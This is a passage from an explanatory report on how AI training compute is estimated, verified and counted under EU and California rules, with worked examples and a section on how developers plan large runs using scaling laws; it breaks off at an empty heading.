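The developers' own measurements explain most of these results. Llama's chips ran at about 41% utilisation for a little over 90% of the time, which gives about 37% overall. Beam's ran at 18% for 77% of the time, which gives 14% overall.

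DeepSeek's measured speed depends on how attention is counted. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the company on its hardware, reports speeds of 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip (39% of peak) and 432 × 10^12 (44%) for the same run. The higher figure includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use, and this doubles the attention count. The difference of 47 × 10^12 must therefore be the attention the model does use. Subtracting it from the lower figure leaves 338 × 10^12, or 34% of peak, almost exactly what the table gives for an operation count that leaves out attention.

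*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3's much lower chip-hours as a sign that better algorithms could keep improving models even if compute stopped growing. The table shows that both developers got about the same share of peak speed from their chips. The saving came from training DeepSeek-V3 with less than a tenth as many operations, mainly because it has far fewer active parameters.

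### What agreement between the methods shows

When the two methods agree at a plausible utilisation, the developer's figures for parameters, tokens, chips and hours are consistent with each other. This is useful but far from proof, because all the figures come from the same company and some may be calculated from others. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly its total of 2.664 million. It probably calculated that total from the cluster's speed and the amount of data, rather than recording how long the chips were in use. If so, the total leaves out idle time, and the two methods were bound to agree.

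The comparison also catches errors that make utilisation look too high more easily than errors that make it look too low. A calculated utilisation of 80% would have to be wrong, since none of the runs above got past 56%. But regulators mainly worry about developers that declare too little compute, and the low utilisation that results could also come from an inefficient cluster. At 40% utilisation with no idle time, Beam's chip-hours would have been enough for a run three times as large, and only Reflection AI's detailed record of slow running and lost time explains the difference.

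Anyone can check the size of a model whose parameters are public. The amount of training data and the chip-hours are harder to confirm, but chip-hours leave traces outside the developer, in rental bills and electricity use.

### How precise outside estimates are

Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database one of three confidence grades. It intends there to be a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, or a factor of 10 of a "likely" one. For "speculative" estimates, the lowest grade, the factor is about 30, as it is for GPT-4, so a speculative estimate would have to exceed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its whole 90% range to be above the EU's threshold. An estimate can still be graded "confident" if utilisation has to be guessed, but not knowing the number format can rule that out, as with the medical language model MedBERT. Its developers trained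 it on one chip for a week but didn't say which format they used, and Epoch AI says this could make the estimate wrong by a factor of four.

When almost nothing about a model or its hardware is public, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. Then it finds the point on each curve that matches the model's score. The method assumes that the developers had similarly good algorithms and data. A company with better ones would appear to have used more compute than it did. The method also requires a finished model, so a regulator can't use it to check a plan before training.

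### Checking a declared plan before the run

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked) and the UK's voluntary testing scheme. None had an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report. Ansari also rated 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to practical use.

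Nobody can measure a training run's compute before it starts, but an outsider can check whether the declared hardware exists and how much compute it could supply. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has booked, their type, how they are connected and how long the booking lasts. Ansari rates providers' records as ready for use because providers already collect this information for billing. A provider's records don't cover chips that the developer owns or rents from another company.

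Chip inventories could fill part of that gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. An inventory therefore gives a rough limit on what a company could train, but usually doesn't show which chips will be used in a particular run. A registry that tracks each chip from the factory would do better. Ansari thinks engineers could build one without new research, partly because so few factories make advanced chips.

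Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips, which needs no new technology. From the number of chips, their peak speed and the planned dates, they could calculate an upper limit on the run's compute. They still couldn't tell whether the developer would keep to its plan. A more ambitious proposal is to build chips that start a large run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. Ansari calls this speculative, and no prototype exists.

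### Checking during and after the run

During training, a cloud provider can add up the chip-hours a customer uses. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, the provider would issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Software can also help distinguish training from other work. In one set of tests, classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who don't cooperate.

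Electricity use gives a rough check on chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each chip, by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by about 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. For 16,384 H100s at 700 watts each, this gives about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An inspector could divide the metered energy by 1.4 kilowatts to get chip-hours, but would still have to guess utilisation to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

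A meter reading also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Climate simulations can use as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Changes in power use over time may help identify training. Meta saw power swings of tens of megawatts when its chips all paused or restarted together. Such swings are less likely in a data centre that serves many customers independently. Satellites reliably detect facilities larger than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but this shows only that a facility exists.

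The most direct check would be for the chips to count their own operations. The H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for debugging and aren't secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in 2026, secure counters would be widespread in the early 2030s at the earliest. A simple counter would also include recomputation and work for customers, so someone would still have to separate the operations that count as training.

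Other proposals would collect evidence for later inspection. A developer could regularly save copies of the model during training, together with a record of the training data. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the run and check whether they got the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record a cluster's network traffic as evidence of how the developer used the cluster. Secure areas inside chips could in principle certify what a program did, but Ansari found that on AI chips they didn't yet work across several chips, let alone thousands.

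The table summarises Ansari's ratings.

| Check | When it is possible | What it can establish | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud provider's records | Before (bookings), during and after (use) | Chip-hours with that provider | Ready |
| Site inspection | Before, during and after | Which chips are present | Ready |
| Chip registry | Before | How many chips a company has | Near-term |
| Approval by several parties | Before | Permission for the run | Speculative |
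| Power metering | During and after | Rough level of activity | Ready for coarse checks |
| Secure counting on the chip | During and after | Operations performed | Needs research |
| Repeating parts of the run | After, from records made during it | Whether the declared training took place | Needs research |

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that are already under supervision. They argue that inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic would be technically enough to stop a monitored facility from breaking an agreement, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. They set aside legal, commercial and political obstacles. Preventing a violation is easier than measuring a run, however. A shutdown guarantees that no training takes place, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP really used 12 × 10^24.

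All these checks rely on hardware that someone has declared or found, and undeclared or dispersed training would weaken them. If smaller amounts of compute come to matter, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail, because smaller facilities are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

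## What counts towards the total, and how far a forecast can miss

A developer that knows its model's size, data and chips still has to decide which computation to count in the total. Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 600 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. By 6ND, pre-training takes 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% below California's threshold of 10^26. The developer also plans reinforcement learning that takes 15% as much compute as pre-training. Of the 25 trillion tokens, 5 trillion are synthetic data, written by an older model of the same size, and the developer keeps this data private.

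Whether this project exceeds 10^26 depends on which of these activities count. Cumulative training compute is the total across the training stages a rule counts, and the EU and California define that total differently.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act describes the total briefly in Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the front. The total includes compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines gives more detail. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes anything that updates the model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both count.

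For private synthetic data, the developer counts the compute for the forward passes that produced it, including those for text it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

When a developer builds a model by averaging the parameters of several trained models, or by starting from the parameters of an existing one, the compute used to produce those parameters also counts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) considered ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommended counting only the largest, because combining models adds little capability, though they acknowledged that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's wording instead suggests adding up the compute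 of all ten, which gives a total ten times as large.

The European Commission also lists work that developers need not count:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them
- training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one
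- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- recomputation to save memory

The exclusions for reward models and parent models cover only the compute used to train them. Running a parent model to write private training data still counts as synthetic data generation. In the invented project, the developer therefore counts the compute used to write the 5 trillion tokens, but not the much larger amount used to train the older model.

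All this applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the lower figure of 10^23, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Compute used to generate private data can therefore count towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

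### California's wording

California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The 2023 US executive order used the same 10^26 figure but left open whether fine-tuning counted, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out.

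The California definition doesn't address synthetic data, merged parameters, distillation or failed experiments. On the more natural reading, generating synthetic training data comes before the run and doesn't count, though a lawyer could argue that it is part of "computing for the original training run".

The two systems also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, the limit would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could do the planned reinforcement learning, at 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, and stay well below that limit, but the original developer has to count the same work towards its own total. California's definition of a frontier developer is less clear. It refers to the compute that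 "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests only the company's own compute matters, but it also adds the original run to any later modifications.

### The invented run under both rules

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so it costs two operations per parameter instead of six.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | EU guidelines | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 6 × 600 billion × 25 trillion | 9.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
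| Reinforcement learning | 15% of pre-training | 1.35 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the private synthetic data | 2 × 600 billion × 5 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Total | | | 1.095 × 10^26 | 1.035 × 10^26 |

The project exceeds 10^26 either way, though by only 3.5% on California's count. The difference hardly matters in the EU, because pre-training alone is nine times the 10^25 threshold.

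If the developer plans the reinforcement learning from the start, it knows before pre-training that it will cross 10^26. California's definition covers this case because it includes a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute.

Suppose instead that the developer decides to use reinforcement learning only after pre-training. On California's count, the total is 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP when reinforcement learning begins, and it crosses the threshold 74% of the way through that stage. If the compute used to generate the synthetic data also counted, the total would start at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold 30% of the way through.

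Discarded data can change the result much more, even when the finished dataset stays the same size. If the developer keeps only half of the older model's output, generation takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the project passes 10^26 before pre-training ends. If it keeps one token in ten, generation takes 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU total rises to 1.6 × 10^26.

Erben and colleagues argued for leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count, although they acknowledged that recital 111 includes it. They said the same example might take vastly more compute to produce under a strict filter than under a loose one, and a developer can use the data again for other models. They would still count the compute spent generating data that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Choosing one move in those games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP,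 and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

There is good reason to count the compute used to generate training data, even though the arithmetic is awkward. In reinforcement learning, a language model also produces the attempts it learns from, and a rule that ignored generation would give developers an incentive to move work into that step.

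### Ways to lower the count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that narrow accounting rules encourage manipulation. They are most concerned about distillation, because a developer can train a large model, use its outputs to train another cheaply, and report only the second training run. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted $6 million budget excluded the cost of training R1.

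They praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude it. In the invented project, if training the older model took as much compute as the new model's pre-training, counting that compute would raise the EU total from about 1.1 × 10^26 to 2.0 × 10^26.

The developer could also lower its EU total through the exclusion for public synthetic data. Publishing its 5 trillion tokens would take off 6 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model. The Commission excludes this data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example in the previous six months. This would close the loophole with little extra work, since a developer knows which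 data it published.

Safety training is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, so that counting its compute doesn't discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming but counts safety training because it updates the model's parameters.

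The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up, recommends a narrower count in its *Issue Brief*. This count leaves out discarded versions of a model and allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues proposed a looser limit, which the Commission didn't adopt. It would have let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of training compute. In the invented project, reinforcement learning and data generation together make up 18% of the EU total, so the developer could have left both out and arrived at 9.0 × 10^25, below 10^26.

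### The 30% margin

The Commission measures its 30% margin against the figure that the developer reports. The developer also has to document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

Rounded to two digits, the EU total for the invented run is 1.1 × 10^26, and 30% either way gives a range from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Even the low end is more than seven times the EU's threshold. But the range falls on both sides of California's threshold of 10^26, so an estimate this imprecise couldn't show whether the run exceeds it. California's definition doesn't include a margin for error, so a developer there that forecasts 9.0 × 10^25 and uses 30% more would be over the threshold, at 1.17 × 10^26.

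An estimate with a 30% margin of error can show whether a model will cross a threshold only if the estimate is below 77% or above 143% of that threshold. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, estimates between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP are inconclusive. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls in this range whether or not it includes attention.

The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer whose forecast is below 10^25 still has to monitor its actual and expected compute, in case the total reaches the threshold later.

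For some developers, 30% may be a demanding standard. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on operation counts with estimates based on chips and running time for 23 models whose developers had published enough details. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A developer should do better than outsiders working from publications because it has its own records, but the comparison shows careful estimators can easily disagree by more than 30%.

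They therefore suggested that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the two methods gave 9.0 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^26 for the same work, the geometric mean would be 1.06 × 10^26. The Commission lets developers choose one method, so a developer that wanted to stay below 10^26 could report the lower estimate if it could defend that figure as its best judgement.

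### What changes after planning

According to Erben and colleagues, the forecast improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how large the model will be and how much compute it could use, so the forecast is very uncertain. One to three months before, the developer has a model design and a planned amount of data. In the last two weeks, the configuration is final and the developer has committed the chips, so the estimate is reliable.

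That certainty applies mostly to pre-training. In the invented project, the developer can be confident about the 9.0 × 10^25 for pre-training when the run begins. It is less sure about the 1.35 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. That stage happens months later, and the compute it uses determines whether the total exceeds 10^26.

| Change after planning | Effect on the total |
| --- | --- |
| 1 trillion more tokens in pre-training | Adds 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
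| Reinforcement learning at 25% of pre-training instead of 15% | Adds 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Going back five days in a 60-day run and repeating them | Adds 7.5 × 10^24 if the lost work counts |
| Keeping half the synthetic data instead of all of it | Adds 6.0 × 10^24 under the EU guidelines |

A longer run is the simplest case. If the model is still improving when the data runs out, the developer may keep training. An extra 2.8 trillion tokens, 11% more than planned, would take pre-training alone past 10^26.

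It is less clear whether to count training steps abandoned in a restart. After a hardware failure, the chips return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat a short stretch of training. If something has gone wrong with the training itself, the developer may go back several days. An estimate based on model size and data leaves out the abandoned steps, while one based on chip time includes them unless the developer subtracts them. The Commission doesn't mention restarts, but its general rule suggests that developers can ignore steps that contributed nothing to the final model. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches, while Casper and colleagues would count them.

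If the developer keeps to its 25 trillion tokens, a slower cluster makes the run longer but doesn't change the number of operations. If the end date is fixed instead, utilisation of 35% rather than the expected 40% cuts pre-training compute from 9.0 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total can also grow after release. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, even once the model is on the market. California likewise counts "any subsequent" fine-tuning. Two small updates of 3 × 10^24 each would therefore push a model released at 9.5 × 10^25 past 10^26.

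### How large post-training has become

For older models, a developer could ignore post-training and still forecast the total well. Erben and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of pre-training, assuming around 9,000 steps with 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example. The Allen Institute for AI later trained Tülu 405B, a version of Llama, to prefer better-rated answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute for Llama's original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

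Reinforcement learning for reasoning has raised the share of compute used after pre-training. About 4% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours went to everything after pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget. They added that they probably wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier, so a forecast that uses last year's proportions could miss a similar change.

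If reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of total compute, it adds 25% to the pre-training compute. With R1's proportions, the invented project would use 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning instead of 1.35 × 10^25, and the total under California's rules would be 1.125 × 10^26. A developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would reach 10^26 with a pre-training run of only 5 × 10^25.

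R1 dates from January 2025, so its share may be a poor guide to newer models. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had published details of how it divided its compute. Other late stages can be large too. For the largest of the November 2026 K2-Horizon models, mid-training took about 27% of the combined pre-training and mid-training compute, and a forecast that covered only the main run would have left it out.

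### Experiments outside the final run

Neither the EU nor California clearly requires developers to count the compute used for experiments before the final training run. These experiments can account for much of the compute used to develop a model, and probably did for GPT-5.

*It's All Training* (2026) gives an exact breakdown for a much smaller project, in which a team built a synthetic dataset called SYNTH and used it to train small language models. Jobs related to the dataset took 16,044 H100-hours. Of these, 6,145 (38%) went into producing the final version, and the rest went into exploratory work. Generation used about two-thirds of all the hours, and training used less than a third.

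The team estimates that producing the final dataset took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 20% utilisation. Because the dataset is public, a developer that trains on it in the EU need not count any of this compute. The exploratory work need not count either, to the extent that the team used it only to learn what to do. One small project can't show how a frontier laboratory divides its compute, but it shows how much a developer can leave out of the total while following the rules.

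Erben and colleagues defend leaving discarded experiments out of the total because their lessons benefit the field rather than one model. A laboratory may also use the same experiment for five later models, and no formula can divide its compute fairly among them. Casper and colleagues accept that such cases are ambiguous but would count all the compute a developer uses while developing a model, because otherwise the developer could relabel essential work as research.

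They also propose that developers submit an itemised report that gives the purpose, calculation and compute of each activity, and a reason for anything left out. For the invented project, a regulator would see separate entries of 9.0 × 10^25 for pre-training, 1.35 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 6 × 10^24 for data generation, and could work out the total under either rule.

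## How developers plan a large training run

A developer can report a compute forecast because it needs one before it can sensibly start a large run. The run occupies scarce chips for weeks or months, costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and is hard to repeat if the result disappoints. So the developer decides in advance how many operations its budget allows, uses small models to work out how best to use them, and books the hardware. A recital of the EU's AI Act relies on this planning.

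When planning a run, developers forecast its compute, the model's loss, and what the finished model will be able to do. The forecasts get less reliable in that order. Developers largely choose the compute themselves. A good forecast of the loss can come within 1%, but forecasts of a particular ability, such as solving maths problems, can miss by more than ten percentage points.

### What a single run costs

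Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the hardware formula and a rental price:

cost = C / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip with the H100's peak speed costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $105–210 million. At 20% utilisation, the run costs twice as much. The 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $46–93 million at these prices.

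Rental prices probably overstate what the largest developers pay, since most own their chips or have private deals. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those that added up hardware depreciation and energy. Epoch AI projected from the same research that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

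Better algorithms can make a run far cheaper. In September 2026 the start-up Magic trained a model for about $4 million that predicted text better than any open base model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) estimates from scaling laws that matching it with other training recipes would have cost more than $100 million.

The final run is usually a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on it in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The final run's share of operations may differ from its share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Part of the remaining spending pays for the pilot runs that make a final run predictable.

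A smaller company may have money for only one attempt. Arcee AI trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, and in its account of the run, the company recalls fearing that it would "fall flat on our faces with a tired wallet".

### Setting the budget and running small models

Developers calculate their compute budget with the hardware formula. A developer that can spare 16,384 H100s for six months, at 40% utilisation, has a budget of about 10^26 FLOP. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, there is a point past which the developer would get a better model by starting later with newer chips and algorithms than by running longer. Epoch AI uses this tradeoff to estimate the longest run worth doing.

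Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a compute budget fixes only the product of the two. A model that is too large leaves too little compute to train it on much data, while one that is too small can't make full use of the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta looked for the best split. At each of several small budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, Meta trained models of different sizes, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run used the same compute. The losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve, and Meta took the bottom of the curve as the best split for that budget.

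Meta then fitted a line through these best splits and extended it to the real budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest pilot. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The coefficients printed in the paper give only about 10 trillion tokens, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. With the line extended this far, an error of 0.01 in the fitted exponent would change the number of tokens by about 9%. An error of that size does little harm, because the U-shaped curves get flatter as the budget grows. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

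Developers also use pilot runs to choose the model's design and data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports on a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size and fits a curve of loss against compute. For each proposed change, it calculates how much compute the old design would need to match the new design's loss. A ratio of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute. Microsoft looks for changes whose advantage lasts as the models grow.

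Microsoft also calculates this ratio for training time, and the two ratios can favor different layouts. One alternative layout scored 1.03 on operations but 0.82 on time. Microsoft kept its existing layout, which needed slightly more operations but finished sooner. A developer trying to save time or money may not choose the plan with the fewest FLOP.

Small-scale results can also mislead. In Microsoft AI's pilot runs, a data mixture rich in science and maths beat a mixture rich in code on a test of science text. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it midway through training. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which helped small models more than large ones. By 6ND, each of the two larger runs took about 2.8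 × 10^24 FLOP, so together they used almost as much compute as the main pre-training run, which took 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The loss formula

A scaling law summarises the pilot runs in a formula. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the most common one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having limited data. The developer estimates E, A, B, α and β from its pilot runs. DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

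The table applies these values to two DeepMind models that used similar amounts of compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher had four times as many parameters, but it was short of data. Chinchilla outperformed it, as the formula predicts.

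Developers can find the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters (N) and tokens (D) by substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and finding the N that minimizes the loss. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. DeepMind's pilot runs suggested that N and D should grow at roughly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale.

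With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N = √(C/120). This gives about 290 billion parameters for 10^25 FLOP and 910 billion for 10^26.

### Why developers now train smaller models on more data

Few developers still follow the rule of 20. The table shows how far five models depart from it. The last column gives how many parameters each model would have under the rule with the same compute.

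| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Parameters under the rule of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 560 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 280 billion |
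| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 860 | 230 billion |

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the data and the model's design. Meta estimated 41 tokens per parameter from its pilot runs. Microsoft AI puts the best range at about 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter for its mixture-of-experts design.

The bigger reason is the compute needed to run the model after training. The rule of 20 minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for later use. The finished model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a dense model of 130 billion parameters instead of 290 billion, it saves about 3.2 × 10^11 operations per token. After the model has processed 31 trillion tokens, the saving equals the training compute. A smaller model also reduces the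 compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out many attempts. Microsoft AI says it trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter because of heavy use.

An outsider therefore can't use the rule of 20 to work out a model's training compute from its size. For MAI-Base-1, 120N² gives 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fortieth of the compute actually used.

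### How two scaling laws came to disagree

Before DeepMind's Chinchilla, developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, under which the best model size grows as C^0.88, where C is training compute. DeepMind's exponent was about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the best model is 58 times as large under the older law and ten times as large under DeepMind's. Developers who followed the older law built models, including GPT-3, that were too big for their data.

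In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found the causes by reproducing the older law and correcting its method step by step. They analysed more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. At each step, they calculated the exponent and the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget.

| Method | Exponent | Best size for Chinchilla's budget |
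| --- | --- | --- |
| Older method, reproduced | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Output projection included in the operation count | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Gradual reduction of the update size as well | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Settings tuned for each model size, without the gradual reduction | 0.50 | 77 billion |

The counting error alone accounts for more than a third of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues left out the output projection, the model's last step, which lowered the operation count by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. This uneven undercount changed the slope of the line, which produced a very large error at Chinchilla's scale, 23,000 times the largest pilot budget. Kaplan and colleagues also gradually increased the size of the updates at the start of training. This warm-up was so long that small models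 spent much of their training in it.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found by contrast that the method of counting parameters mattered much less than tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. All six counting methods they tried gave reasonable laws. With 4 combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

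The two results are compatible because they concern different forecasts. Lourie and colleagues predicted loss at a size they had chosen, while Porian and colleagues predicted the best size, a forecast that is more sensitive to changes in the line's slope. Both found that careless tuning distorts small models most. Small pilot runs therefore need the most thorough tuning, which is one reason experiments cost so much.

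### Reserving the cluster and deciding when to stop

The developer next fits the plan to its hardware, which can mean changing the model. Microsoft AI based its final model on the largest design in its ladder, which had 35.6 billion active parameters, then altered some dimensions to suit its chips and software. This reduced the count to 34.7 billion. It assigned 8,192 chips to pre-training and the first stage of mid-training, and 4,096 to a short final stage on long passages.

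The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and its schedule affects how firmly the plan fixes the amount of data. Microsoft lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve that reached its minimum at 30 trillion tokens. On a schedule like this, a run that stops early misses the gains from the final small updates, and a run that continues past the end may need a new schedule. Other developers hold the learning rate steady and lower it only in a final phase, which leaves the end date open and makes a compute forecast less firm.

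During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to resume training. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a breakdown, but the chips may have to pause during each save. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, also keeps some checkpoints permanently so it can return to a much earlier stage. For its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin kept one every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 80 to 340 billion tokens.

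Developers also need to know when a run is going wrong. A sudden jump in loss is the obvious sign, but models often recover from one. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al., 2026) proposes an earlier warning, based on its finding that the loss curves of well-configured models of different sizes coincide after rescaling. A large run that drifts away from the shared curve probably has a problem, even if its loss is still falling. Developers can also use this comparison to stop unpromising pilot runs early.

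### Forecasts of the loss

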